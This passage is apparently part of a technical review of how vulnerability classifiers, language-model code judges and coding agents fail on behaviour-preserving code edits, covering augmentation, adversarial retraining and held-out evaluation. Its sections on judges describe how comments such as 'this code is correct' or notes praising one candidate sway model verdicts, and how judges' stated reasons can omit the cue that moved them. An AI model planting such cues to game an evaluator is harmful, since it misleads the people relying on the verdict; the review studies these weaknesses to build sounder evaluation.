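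Verifying the labels is essential because a search for failures also collects programs with wrong labels. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 probes and gives 200 of them the wrong label. The classifier is right about 180 of these, so they look like failures. It also makes real mistakes on 490 of the other 9,800. Programs with wrong labels are 2% of the probes but 27% of the 670 apparent failures. Training on all 670 would teach the classifier to repeat the labelling errors.

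### Three results that look alike

Take the invented classifier that treats any call to `log` as evidence of safety. A researcher writes a harmless log line into 500 vulnerable functions, confirms that they are all still vulnerable, and adds them to the training data. The retrained classifier then catches most new vulnerable functions that contain this line. There are three possible explanations:

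- The classifier no longer gives any weight to log calls.
- A new misconception has replaced the old one. The researcher added log lines only to vulnerable functions, so the classifier may now treat a log call as evidence of a vulnerability.
- The classifier has learned to ignore this particular log line, but still treats other logging calls as evidence of safety.

Two further tests can tell these cases apart. The figures below are invented:

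| | Recall, same log line | Recall, other logging calls | False alarms on safe functions with the log line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Misconception gone | 85% | 85% | 5% |
| Misconception replaced | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| Only the tested edit learned | 85% | 25% | 5% |

Adding the log line to equal shares of vulnerable and safe functions would help prevent the reversal, because the line would then carry no information about the class. But the new misconception could also be unrelated to logging, such as one about an error message that often appears in repaired functions. None of the three columns would reveal such a misconception. Finding it requires tests with edits absent from the training data.

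### Risse and Böhme's first algorithm

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme turn this idea into an algorithm. Its inputs are a training set $Tr$, a test set $Te$ and $N$ semantics-preserving transformations $t_1, \dots, t_N$. Let $A[X, Y]$ be the score of a classifier trained on $X$ and tested on $Y$. The algorithm works as follows:

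1. Train the classifier on $Tr$ and test it on $Te$. This gives the baseline, $A[Tr, Te]$.
2. Apply one transformation to the whole test set and test the same classifier again.
3. Apply that transformation to the whole training set as well, train a new copy of the classifier, and test it on the test set from step 2.
4. Test the new copy on test sets edited with each of the other transformations.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every transformation.

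The algorithm then subtracts the baseline from each score and averages the differences from steps 2, 3 and 4 separately:

$$\text{test only} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \big(A[Tr, t_k(Te)] - A[Tr, Te]\big)$$

$$\text{same edit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \big(A[t_k(Tr), t_k(Te)] - A[Tr, Te]\big)$$

$$\text{different edit} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_k \sum_{j \neq k} \big(A[t_k(Tr), t_j(Te)] - A[Tr, Te]\big)$$

Here is a toy example with three transformations and a baseline accuracy of 70%:

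| Training data | Test: renamed | Test: comments added | Test: parameters reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 66 | 64 | 62 |
| Renamed | 69 | 63 | 61 |
| Comments added | 65 | 68 | 62 |
| Parameters reordered | 65 | 62 | 67 |

The test-only scores in the top row are 4, 6 and 8 points below the baseline, an average loss of 6 points. The scores for training and testing with the same edit are 69, 68 and 67, an average loss of 2 points. Training on the tested edit therefore restores 4 of the 6 lost points, or 67%. The other six scores, for training and testing with different edits, are 7, 9, 5, 8, 5 and 8 points below the baseline. Their average loss is 7 points, so training on a different edit makes the loss 17% larger.

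### What the published percentages mean

Risse and Böhme ran the algorithm with 11 transformations on six pre-trained transformers and two datasets. One dataset was Devign. The other, VulDeePecker, consists of C and C++ samples that mostly concern buffer and resource management errors. These are the changes from the baseline, in points of accuracy for Devign and of F1 for VulDeePecker:

| Classifier | Devign: test only | Same edit | Different edit | VulDeePecker: test only | Same edit | Different edit |
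|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 | −2.8 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| CoTexT | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 | −9.3 | −0.6 | −9.1 |
| CodeBERT | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 | −4.5 | −0.7 | −8.2 |
| VulBERTa | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −8.2 | −0.9 | −7.3 |
| PLBart | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −3.5 |

Risse and Böhme report that training classifiers on the same edit used to test them restored 69.0% of the lost score on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different edit increased the loss by an average of 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker. All four percentages are relative to the initial loss on the edited test set, not to the classifier's score. For example, training on a different edit increased CodeBERT's loss on Devign from 3.4 to 4.0 points, or by 18%. The 30.2% figure is the average of six such increases.

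Averaging ratios in this way gives a lot of weight to classifiers that initially lost little. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker more than tripled, but only from 0.6 to 2.0 points. Averaging the points in the table before dividing gives further losses of about 26% and 32%. On Devign, the average loss grew from 2.5 to 3.2 points, a difference of about 19 functions in a test set of 2,732. GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa did slightly better on VulDeePecker after training on a different edit. The evidence that augmentation doesn't carry over to other edits is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

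This experiment also differs from the usual retraining loop in that the algorithm edits every training function, so the edited versions replace the originals instead of being added to them. A classifier trained only on functions with an extra comment may do worse on functions without one. The three outputs don't include the retrained classifiers' scores on unedited functions, so we can't distinguish this general decline in performance from a failure to cope with the new edit.

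In another experiment, Risse and Böhme restored part of the lost accuracy by making the training set more varied. They edited each training function with one transformation chosen at random from a set of ten, excluding the one used in the test. However, some of the ten are similar. For example, one inserts a comment and another inserts code from the training set as a comment, so a classifier tested on one can still be trained on the other. Earlier studies that found augmentation carries over to new edits had the same weakness. Risse and Böhme point out that these studies trained and tested on similar types of edits, such as two ways of choosing new variable names.

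### Training on simplified programs

Suneja and colleagues had more success with programs that keep the flaw but have less code around it. They ran delta debugging on the training programs, kept the intermediate versions that compiled, and used the static analyser Infer to label each one. In one example, a function writes just past the end of a ten-element array. Delta debugging deletes an unrelated statement, then the value being written, which turns the illegal write into an illegal read.

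Signal-aware Recall counts a detection only if the flaw survives when delta debugging shrinks the program. Retraining on generated programs raised a graph network's Signal-aware Recall on the Juliet test suite from 12.8% to 61.8%, while ordinary recall stayed at almost 100%. Adding more ordinary programs instead brought no improvement on Juliet, so the gain didn't come just from having more data. On the artificial s-bAbI programs, Signal-aware Recall reached about 96% of ordinary recall after retraining, more than double the original ratio. On real functions, that ratio improved by only 13.3%.

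These gains were tested only on kinds of change seen in training. The same reduction method and analyser produced both the training examples and the test, so the networks learned from thousands of fragments which ones count as safe and were then tested on similar fragments. It is unknown whether they also became better at telling a complete vulnerable function from its repair.

Suneja and colleagues also tried curriculum learning, in which the network receives simple examples before complicated ones. They sorted the original training programs by measures such as length and estimated difficulty. This raised the graph network's ratio on s-bAbI by up to 32%. The improvement can't come from familiarity with fragments, because the training set contained none. But the method didn't improve the convolutional and recurrent networks on s-bAbI or the graph network on Juliet, and the gain on real functions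 was only 3.5%.

### Training on adversarial examples

Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) describe a tool called CODA in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*. For each program, CODA finds similar training programs from the class the classifier considers second most likely. It then makes the original look more like them without changing its behaviour. In one example, CodeBERT correctly classified a sorting function with 96.5% probability. CODA replaced the function's `for` loops with `while` loops and renamed two variables using names from a function that detects palindromes. CodeBERT then classified the sorting function as a palindrome checker with 90.9% probability.

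Tian and colleagues tested three pre-trained models on five tasks. They split each test set in half, generated examples from one half for training, and used the other half to produce failures for the test. Besides CODA's own failures, they used those of two other tools. ALERT only renames identifiers, and CARROT also inserts code that never runs. Retraining on CODA's examples corrected these shares of the failures:

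| | CODA's failures | ALERT's failures | CARROT's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tasks and models | 74% | 66% | 62% |
| Vulnerability detection, CodeBERT | 39% | 34% | 30% |
| Vulnerability detection, GraphCodeBERT | 34% | 24% | 22% |
| Vulnerability detection, CodeT5 | 53% | 44% | 82% |

This partly tests the retrained models on unseen changes. CODA never inserts dead code, so some of CARROT's failures involve an edit absent from the added examples. But CARROT also renames identifiers, and the results don't separate the two kinds of edit. For vulnerability detection, the hardest of the five tasks for these models, retraining corrected fewer than half of the failures in most cases.

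The failures came from searches on the original classifiers, and Tian and colleagues don't report searching the retrained ones. Retraining corrected 74% of those failures, but a new search might still find just as many others. They also report that retraining with CODA changed accuracy on the original test sets by less than one percentage point. However, the training data now included edited copies of half the functions in those test sets, so this result doesn't show that accuracy on new functions stayed the same.

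### Functions written by a language model

Ouchebara and Dupont (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation*, used the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to enlarge a set of 576 vulnerable functions. The model either wrote new functions with a given type of vulnerability or rewrote existing ones with at least two of 18 standard edits, such as renaming or adding dead code. Each method added 3,348 functions. Ouchebara and Dupont then trained CodeBERT to assign vulnerable functions to nine CWE types. Its F1 score, averaged over the types, rose from 0.62 to 0.64 with new functions, 0.65 with rewritten ones and 0.67 with both.

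On a test set of only 83 functions, retraining with both new and rewritten functions raised the number of correct answers from 56 to 59. For integer overflow, which had five test functions, the F1 score rose from 0.25 to 0.44 with new functions and fell to zero with rewritten ones. The task also had no "safe" class, so it couldn't measure whether the classifier had become better at recognising flaws. Ouchebara and Dupont did not test the classifier on unseen kinds of change.

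The labels are also uncertain. Ouchebara and Dupont asked GPT-5.1 Thinking to check a sample of the new functions, and it did not confirm the intended vulnerability in any of them. For most of the nine vulnerability types, it did not confirm any of the original functions either, although people had checked that dataset by hand, so the model may be wrong. Ouchebara and Dupont did not check the labels of the rewritten functions because they reasoned that the edits preserve the vulnerability by design, but a prompt can't guarantee this.

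### A network that learns to hide bugs

Instead of collecting failures once, researchers can make the search part of the training. BugLab, which Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, introduced for Python, trains two networks against each other. A selector chooses a bug to insert into a working function, and a detector has to find and repair it. If $L$ is the detector's error, the objective is

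$$\max_{\text{selector}} \; \min_{\text{detector}} \; \text{average } L(\text{function with the selected bug})$$

The possible bugs are variable misuses, swapped arguments, wrong operators and wrong literals (fixed values such as `1` or `True`). The selector picks five bugs for each function, and the detector trains on the five faulty versions and the unchanged original. The selector then trains to choose bugs like the one that was hardest to repair, as measured by the detector's errors. The two networks train alternately because a gradient can't pass through the choice of an edit.

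Allamanis and colleagues compared this with inserting bugs at random. They tested the detectors on inserted bugs and on 2,374 real ones from the history of Python packages. These are the results for a graph network:

| Training | Inserted bugs repaired | Real bugs repaired | Repaired functions recognised as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of random bugs | 62.4% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| New random bugs throughout training | 69.4% | 21.2% | 47.5% |
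| Bugs from the selector | 69.6% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Bugs from the selector, plus harmless edits | 70.3% | 26.4% | 32.6% |

The selector made almost no difference on inserted bugs but helped with real ones. It also led to more false alarms on repaired functions than new random bugs did. Still, the detector got better at ranking real bugs above correct code, and its area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.108 to 0.160. The real bugs are a stronger test than those in the studies of simplified or rewritten programs, because no generator produced them. But Allamanis and colleagues kept only real bugs that match their four kinds, so the test doesn't cover new kinds of mistake.

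Rewarding a selector for choosing hard bugs does not make it choose realistic ones. Swapped arguments made up 24% of its bugs but 12% of the real ones, while wrong comparison operators made up 7% of its bugs and 17% of the real ones. Some of its changes did not affect the program's behaviour. For example, Python's `find` method never returns a number below −1, so changing `x.find(y) == -1` to `x.find(y) <= -1` has no effect. Such changes were still labelled as bugs in the training data, and the detector learned to report them. Allamanis and colleagues inspected 1,000 of the detector's warnings about widely used packages and found that 19 were real bugs.

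### From inserted bugs to real ones

He and colleagues attribute such low precision to training sets that contain unrealistic bugs, and far too many of them. They therefore trained their CuBERT-based detectors in two phases. In the first phase, half of the functions had inserted bugs. The second used a few hundred real bugs and many more correct functions, for example 626 variable misuses and 118,888 correct functions. The test functions came from other projects.

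| Training | Variable misuse: precision | Recall | Wrong operator: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both, mixed in one phase | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.5% |
| Two phases, inserted bugs in both | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Inserted bugs, then real ones | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

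When trained only on inserted bugs, the variable-misuse detector found 119 of the 336 real bugs but gave about 3,470 warnings. After both training phases, it found 46 and gave 71 warnings. For wrong operators, the second phase removed most of the false alarms and lowered recall by only five percentage points.

The detector trained on inserted bugs in both phases had lower precision and recall than the one trained on real bugs in the second phase. The inserted-bug detector had also trained on a realistic share of correct functions, but this only made it more cautious. Training on all the data mixed together also worked poorly, probably because the inserted bugs vastly outnumbered the real ones. The same could happen if a researcher combines thousands of generated probes with a few hundred real failures in one training set.

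He and colleagues then applied the second phase to a graph network trained on BugLab's bugs. For wrong operators, precision rose from 3% to 52% and recall fell from 56% to 32%. For variable misuse, precision rose from 1% to 67%, but the detector gave only three warnings and found two of the 336 bugs. A realistic second phase can therefore remove false alarms by making the detector give very few warnings, which precision alone would not show.

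### Pairs with opposite labels

More recent work tries to teach the classifier which difference matters. *VISION* (2025) trains it on functions paired with counterfactuals, which are minimally changed versions with the opposite label. In one example, a permission check appears next to an assignment to the variable `mode`. A classifier may come to rely on such assignments if they are more common in one class. When both versions of a function contain the assignment and only one is vulnerable, the assignment can't help the classifier tell them apart.

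Training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions stops the classifier from benefiting from features that both versions share, but it can still rely on features that the edit introduces. Most repairs add code, so the classifier may learn that added code means "safe", which would replace one misconception with another. *VISION* measures success on pairs of the same form as the training pairs, so a classifier with this new misconception could still score well. Adding harmless checks to some vulnerable training functions would make this shortcut less useful.

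Another option is to change the training objective. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) proposes counterfactual constraints for classifiers that judge single functions. In general, a constraint of this kind adds a penalty if the output for a vulnerable function $v$ isn't sufficiently above the output for its repair $r$, for instance

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.2 - (f(v) - f(r))\big)$$

With $f(v) = 0.40$ and $f(r) = 0.55$, the order is wrong and the penalty is 0.35. With $f(v) = 0.95$ and $f(r) = 0.70$, the penalty is zero, but the classifier flags both functions at a threshold of 0.5. Training therefore needs the ordinary objective as well as the constraint.

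Some evidence from bug detection suggests that this approach helps. In their first phase, He and colleagues penalised the network for representing a correct function and its faulty copy with similar internal vectors. Without this penalty, precision on real bugs fell from 64.8% to 60.0% for variable misuse and from 52.3% to 48.0% for wrong operators, while recall hardly changed. For vulnerabilities, training on pairs alone has achieved little. In the TrapEval experiments, recall on pairs after such training was only 5 to 11 percentage points above the false-positive rate.

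### Alternatives to adding data

Normalisation rewrites every program in a standard form before the classifier receives it. A preprocessor can delete comments, standardise white space and replace names with `v1`, `v2` and so on. If $n$ is the normaliser and $t$ is an edit that it cancels out, then

$$n(t(p)) = n(p) \quad \text{and so} \quad f(n(t(p))) = f(n(p))$$

If preprocessing turns two versions of a program into the same input, the verdict can't change between them, whatever the classifier has learned. Augmentation never guarantees this. Risse and Böhme acknowledge that preprocessing could easily handle some of their transformations.

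However, normalisation only helps with edits that somebody has anticipated, and it can discard evidence. The names in `area = width * width` make the bug easy to suspect. After normalisation, the line reads `v1 = v2 * v2`, which is a correct way to square a number. Hiding names is therefore a poor choice for detecting variable misuse. It does less harm for buffer overflows, where the flaw depends on what the code does, but even there names can hint at where a value comes from. Hiding names also leaves other misleading features in place, as Suneja and colleagues found with networks that received placeholders for names.

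A gentler approach leaves the feature in the input and trains the network not to use it. Risse and Böhme describe a method by Rahman and colleagues that uses causal learning to stop vulnerability classifiers from relying on superficial features such as variable names. The method seems to work for simple changes like renaming, but Rahman and colleagues didn't test it on transformations they hadn't trained for. Somebody also has to identify the misleading feature first.

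The classifier can also abstain, passing difficult functions to a person or another tool. In the invented project described earlier, 40 of 10,000 functions compute a remainder with a divisor from outside, and the classifier is wrong about 36 of them. A simple rule that sends these 40 functions to a reviewer avoids all 36 errors, which is worth the extra reviews and needs no retraining. The rule depends on a description of the blind spot that a program can check, which is one reason to look for describable failures.

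Abstaining whenever the probability is close to 0.5 is less reliable, because a misconception can make a classifier confidently wrong. Disagreement between separately trained networks may be a better sign of error. Allamanis and colleagues found that their detectors raised some confident false warnings in odd places, and that these warnings differed between detectors. Averaging the outputs of five detectors raised the share of real bugs they located only from 33.5% to 34.4%, but the experiment didn't test abstaining when the detectors disagreed. Disagreement can't expose a misconception that all the networks share, and they are likely to share one that comes from the training data.

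### A retraining protocol with held-out probes

A retraining experiment should keep some kinds of probe out of training altogether. For the classifier that trusts log calls, the researcher could divide the probes like this:

| Use | Probes |
|---|---|
| Training | Log lines with varied wording and positions, in vulnerable and safe functions |
| Choosing settings | Calls to a harmless function that records the running time |
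| Final test only | Comments that mention a check, unused error messages, reordered statements, vulnerable-patched pairs, and real functions with log calls from other projects |

The experiment then has seven steps:

1. Measure the blind spot on fresh programs and record the original classifier's recall, false alarms and threshold. Without this, there is nothing to compare the retrained classifier with.

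2. Group the probes by what they change, and assign whole groups to training, choosing settings or the final test. Two tools that both rename variables belong in the same group. All versions of one starting function must also stay on the same side of the split, or the classifier may recognise the function itself.

3. Verify the labels of the training probes, especially those that the classifier appears to get wrong. Drop the ones that remain undecided.

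4. Train several copies with the probes and several with the same number of additional ordinary functions. Keep the original training data in both cases. Using different random starting points shows how much the results vary by chance, and the comparison shows whether the probes help more than extra data would.

5. Choose the number of training rounds and the threshold without using the final test. Then test every copy on unedited functions, on new functions with the trained edits, and on each held-out group separately. Report recall and false alarms for each.

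6. Run the original search again on the retrained classifiers, with the same budget and starting functions that were not used in training. If it finds as many failures as before, the retraining has only moved them. Inspect the new failures for a common feature that could be a replacement misconception.

7. If the results on a held-out group lead to another round of retraining, move that group to the training side and prepare a new one for the next final test. Otherwise the researcher gradually fits the classifier to the test, even if no held-out probe ever enters the training data.

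## Do language models and agents that judge code have the same blind spots?

A general-purpose language model can classify code without training for the task. The user prompts it with a question and the program, and the model returns a verdict, usually with an explanation. Researchers call such a model a judge. An agent can also search a project's files, compile the code and run it.

If a probe suggests that a fine-tuned classifier has a misconception, researchers can look for the cause in the classifier's labelled examples. A prompted model has no labelled examples for the task. It learned from an enormous general collection of text and code, which developers rarely publish and which may include the test programs and their repairs. The prompt is also part of the model's input, so a misleading feature can be in the prompt instead of the program.

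The model's explanation may suggest a feature to test, but the verdict may depend on something the explanation leaves out. The verdict can also change between runs on the same input.

### Comments, names and unused code

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked six language models whether programs correctly solved beginner-level contest problems. They used 200 problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one wrong solution per problem. After deleting all comments, they made six kinds of change that leave a program's behaviour alone:

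- a comment stating that the code is correct
- a comment implying that an expert wrote it
- a comment implying that a beginner wrote it
- comments that describe the wrong task
- random 24-letter variable names
- an added function that the program never calls

This table shows three of these changes for Python. Each cell gives the percentage of correct programs that the judge accepted, then the percentage of wrong programs that it accepted, calculated from the published accuracies.

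| Judge | Unedited | "Correct code" comment | Wrong task described | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 / 36.9 | 92.2 / 49.0 | 60.5 / 17.5 | 87.3 / 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 / 36.5 | 88.1 / 48.2 | 68.8 / 23.5 | 84.3 / 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 / 19.3 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 48.7 / 14.5 | 73.0 / 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 / 16.5 | 83.3 / 41.9 | 24.5 / 7.0 | 50.0 / 18.1 |

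The "correct code" comment made every judge accept more programs, both correct and incorrect, and the wrong description made every judge accept fewer. A comment doesn't change what a program does, so the judges have misconceptions like those in fine-tuned classifiers.

However, the judges could still mostly tell correct programs from wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted correct programs 48 percentage points more often than wrong ones before the changes, and about 43 points more often after each of the three changes. For Llama, the "correct code" comment widened this gap from 32.5 to 41.4 points. The comments worked much like moving the threshold of a classifier that outputs a probability. The main exception was the wrong description, which nearly halved Llama's gap.

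Across all models and languages, the wrong description changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average, the beginner comment by 5.6, random names by 4.3 and the unused function by 3.1. Results were similar across the five languages. Larger models were not more robust. The wrong description changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 16.1 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Adding one unused function did not consistently raise or lower accuracy, but adding eight raised the share of wrong Python programs that Gemini accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%.

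Moon and colleagues also prompted Gemini to write test cases for each Python program before judging it. Gemini could not run the tests, so it had to work out the results itself. The average shift fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, compared with 8.4 without the test-writing step. Accuracy on unedited programs fell from 71.6% to 66.75%. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

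### Notes that favour one of two programs

Some judges compare two answers and choose the better one. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested such judges on 5,352 pairs of one good and one bad answer. The tasks were writing a program, repairing one and writing a unit test. They attached a short note to whichever answer came first, for example that it was a refined revision or had a confident tone. They then swapped the answers and asked the judges again.

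These are the results for two small open models on the program-writing task:

| Judge | Note on the first candidate | Chose it when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 61.0% | 55.7% |
| | Confident tone | 92.6% | 91.6% |
| | Long, detailed response | 30.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 67.5% | 24.6% |
| | Confident tone | 76.4% | 33.2% |
| | Long, detailed response | 57.6% | 19.8% |

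Without the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder could barely tell the good answer from the bad one, and adding the note determined its choice in almost every case. Qwen3-4B was much better at the task, but the note still made it choose the first candidate about nine percentage points more often, whether that candidate was right or wrong. The figures for Qwen3-4B cover only the 44% of cases across the three tasks in which it gave a verdict in the required form.

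Agreement between runs can be misleading. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder gave the same verdict twice on only 58.6% of the program-writing pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance. With the note about tone, agreement rose to 86.1%, because the judge almost always chose the candidate with the note.

A judge's written reasons need checking because they may leave out what influenced its choice. In one example, Qwen3-4B first rejected a program because its method of generating palindromes might be wrong. When a note described that program as providing step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose it and called it correct and efficient. The published part of the explanation doesn't mention the note. But chance could also explain the change, since this judge's choices were inconsistent on about 16% of program-writing pairs even without a note.

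Zhao and colleagues also give figures for a GPT model whose version they don't name, but these can't be relied on. They include an apparent drop in test-writing accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0% when a note about rich formatting and trivia was added. In all twelve conditions, with each note and without one, GPT's overall accuracy is higher than Qwen3-4B's by exactly 12.48 points on program writing, 8.50 on repair and 19.03 on test writing. Separate measurements of two models would not produce such constant differences. The evidence from this audit therefore comes from the two small Qwen models.

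### When the agent can run the program

An agent can demonstrate a vulnerability instead of only asserting that it exists. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, the agent has to produce a proof-of-concept input. In the hardest setting, it receives only the source code. It succeeds if its input crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. Each success therefore meets the requirement that the verdict change when the code is repaired, and an agent can't succeed by trusting a comment. Misleading features can still affect where the agent looks and when it gives up.

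Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, noticed that agents' results on CyberGym projects often changed between neighbouring versions with the same flaw. In the networking library Mongoose, an agent found the flaw in one version. The next version does the same thing but has two related function calls in separate files, and the agent followed a false lead there until its budget ran out. A single changed result is weak evidence that the code change affected the agent. If an agent succeeds 63% of the time, two runs on identical code will have different outcomes in nearly half of cases.

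To test the effect systematically, Zhu and colleagues collected real edits by programmers. They filtered a public dataset of code changes down to 2,047 changes in C and C++, then had a language model describe up to three general actions in each. They grouped similar descriptions into 48 kinds of edit and used the 21 most frequent. Examples include moving repeated code into a helper function, replacing branches with a lookup table, checking a return value and moving an unchanging calculation out of a loop.

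DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then applied each kind of edit to the test projects, without knowing where the vulnerability was. After every edit, the researchers rebuilt the project, ran its test suite and replayed the known proof-of-concept input to confirm that the vulnerability was still there. If a check failed, the model received the errors and tried again.

Six combinations of a model and an agent tool then analysed the projects, with three runs per version and a limit of $2 or 100 steps per run:

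| Model and tool | Original code | Average over 21 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53.3% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 26.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 16.7% | 11.7% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Average | 32.8% | 20.4% |

For comparison, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol projects with six standard artificial edits, and it succeeded on an average of 49.7% of them. Its success rate was 66.7% after reformatting, 65.0% after changing `if`-`else` chains to `switch` statements, 58.3% after deleting comments and 53.3% after adding dead code. It was only 31.6% after turning loops into recursion and 23.3% after renaming identifiers, and these two edits were more harmful than the average natural edit.

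The size of an edit didn't determine its effect. Replacing raw pointers with objects that free their own memory changed a median of 368 lines and caused the largest average drop across the six combinations. Renaming functions while keeping the old names as aliases changed a median of 7,215 lines and caused a smaller drop.

The number of tasks behind these results is unclear. Zhu and colleagues describe a selection of 186, but most of the success rates are multiples of one thirtieth, as ten tasks with three runs each would produce. The rates for the raw-pointer edit are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests only eight tasks. If so, part of that edit's apparent effect may come from comparing eight tasks with ten.

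### Budget, reasoning effort and types of failure

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a larger compute budget would help GPT-5.6 Sol with the six edits that had harmed its results most, two from each of three groups (structure, robustness and performance). Success on the original code stayed at 63.3% when the budget rose from $2 to $8. Success on the edited code levelled off at about 42% once the budget reached $4.

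More reasoning helped mainly on the original code. With a fixed budget of $2, the success rate on that code rose from 20% without reasoning to 63.3% at high effort, then fell to 58.3% at maximum effort, probably because the longer reasoning used up the budget. On edited code, it never exceeded 33.2%. The gap between original and edited code stayed at 33 to 35 percentage points when the experiment was repeated up to nine times, so luck in individual runs can't explain it. But this gap is larger than the average one because the experiment used the six most harmful edits.

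The researchers also studied 109 failed runs on six tasks that the agent had solved in their original form. The agent ran out of budget in 20% of these runs, and in the other 80% it stopped after writing an input that didn't trigger the vulnerability. The prompt had told it to test its input with a script and stop when the program crashed, so it could have found out that its answer was wrong. Failed runs averaged 7,091 output tokens, compared with 8,685 for successful ones. Being able to run the program kept wrong answers from being counted as discoveries, but it often didn't lead the agent to the right one.

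### Do the edits make code harder to analyse?

The drop from 63.3% to 36.8% measures how robust the agent is on these tasks. It may exaggerate how much harder the edits make code in general, because the researchers kept only tasks whose original version GPT-5.6 Sol could solve within 20 minutes at extra-high reasoning effort.

The researchers ran the originals again and measured 63.3%, not 100%, so luck in that first run isn't the problem. But the filter also favours projects whose original layout happens to suit the agent. Suppose every version of a project, original or edited, has an even chance of suiting the agent, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time on versions that suit it and 20% of the time on the others. Without a filter, it would solve 50% of both the originals and the edited versions.

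Now keep only the projects whose original the agent solved in one run. Of these originals, 80% suit the agent, so its success rate on them in new runs is

$$0.8 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 68\%$$

On the edited versions it is still 50%. The edits seem to cost 18 points, although on average they do no harm.

A layout can only be lucky if layout matters to the agent. So the filter undermines the conclusion that these edits make code harder for agents, but not the evidence that agents depend on how code is arranged.

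Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this. For four tasks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol's success with the original code was 50%, they also applied four of the edits in reverse:

| Edit | Success after the edit | Success after its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Move repeated code into a helper function | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Replace nested branches with early exits | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Add separate branches for platforms or versions | 25.0% | 0.0% |
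| Move an unchanging calculation out of a loop | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Success fell in both directions for all four edits. It fell even when helper functions were removed, which should have raised it if they made code harder to analyse. We would expect this pattern if the filter had selected originals that were solved by luck. But there were only four tasks with three runs each, so 8.3% is one success in 12 runs.

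Other results suggest that selection isn't the whole explanation. The other five combinations played no part in choosing the tasks, yet their success rates fell by 30% to 40% of their original values. However, the layouts that are easy for GPT-5.6 Sol might also be easy for them, in which case the filter would favour them too. Combining edits lowered success further. For three edits tested on GPT-5.6 Sol, average success was 34.4% when they were applied singly, 26.7% in pairs and 20.0% all together. If edits only replaced layouts that happened to be easy with average ones, the decline should stop at the agent's success rate on unfiltered versions. Nobody has measured that rate, and the drop from 26.7% to 20.0% is a difference of about two successes in 30 runs.

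Memorisation may also explain the results. The CyberGym projects and their repairs are public, so a model may partly recall where the flaw is, and any substantial edit could disturb that memory. Deleting comments and reformatting did little harm, so the memory would have to depend on something else, such as names. Renaming did lower success sharply. But when the agent knew which artificial edit had been used and could first rewrite the code to make it easier to analyse, it regained 25.9 points on average. Its new names need not match the original ones, so the harm from renaming may have come more from lost readability than from disturbed memory. For natural edits, the agent regained only 3.5 points by rewriting.

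Some edits may also have made the vulnerability harder to trigger. The known input still works when replayed, but an added check could block other inputs that worked before. This can't explain most of the drop, because structural edits lowered success by an average of 38.0% of its original value, slightly more than edits that add checks (36.0%).

### Other tests of agents

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects when agents repaired reported faults in whole projects. The study used 54 tasks, four models and two agent tools. Each agent ran 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 variants, each made by applying three edits chosen at random from 14 standard ones. The largest average drop was 6.7 points, about the same as the F1 losses for fine-tuned detectors in TrapEval, though the measures differ. The drop was statistically significant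 in six of the 16 combinations of model, tool and benchmark.

These tasks had also been selected because Claude Opus 4.5 had solved them. Opus had the largest drop, but it had the smallest drop of the four models on the same benchmark with the other tool. Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of the 6.7 points. Among successful runs, edits raised the cost by up to 22.9%, so an agent may solve the same tasks but need more work.

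Filtering doesn't always produce a large drop. Honarvar and colleagues also chose challenges that language models could already solve, yet most single edits did little harm. The agents almost always solved the originals, so the originals must have been easy for them, and a typical variant probably was too. In CyberGym, success on the originals was 63%, so a lucky layout could matter more.

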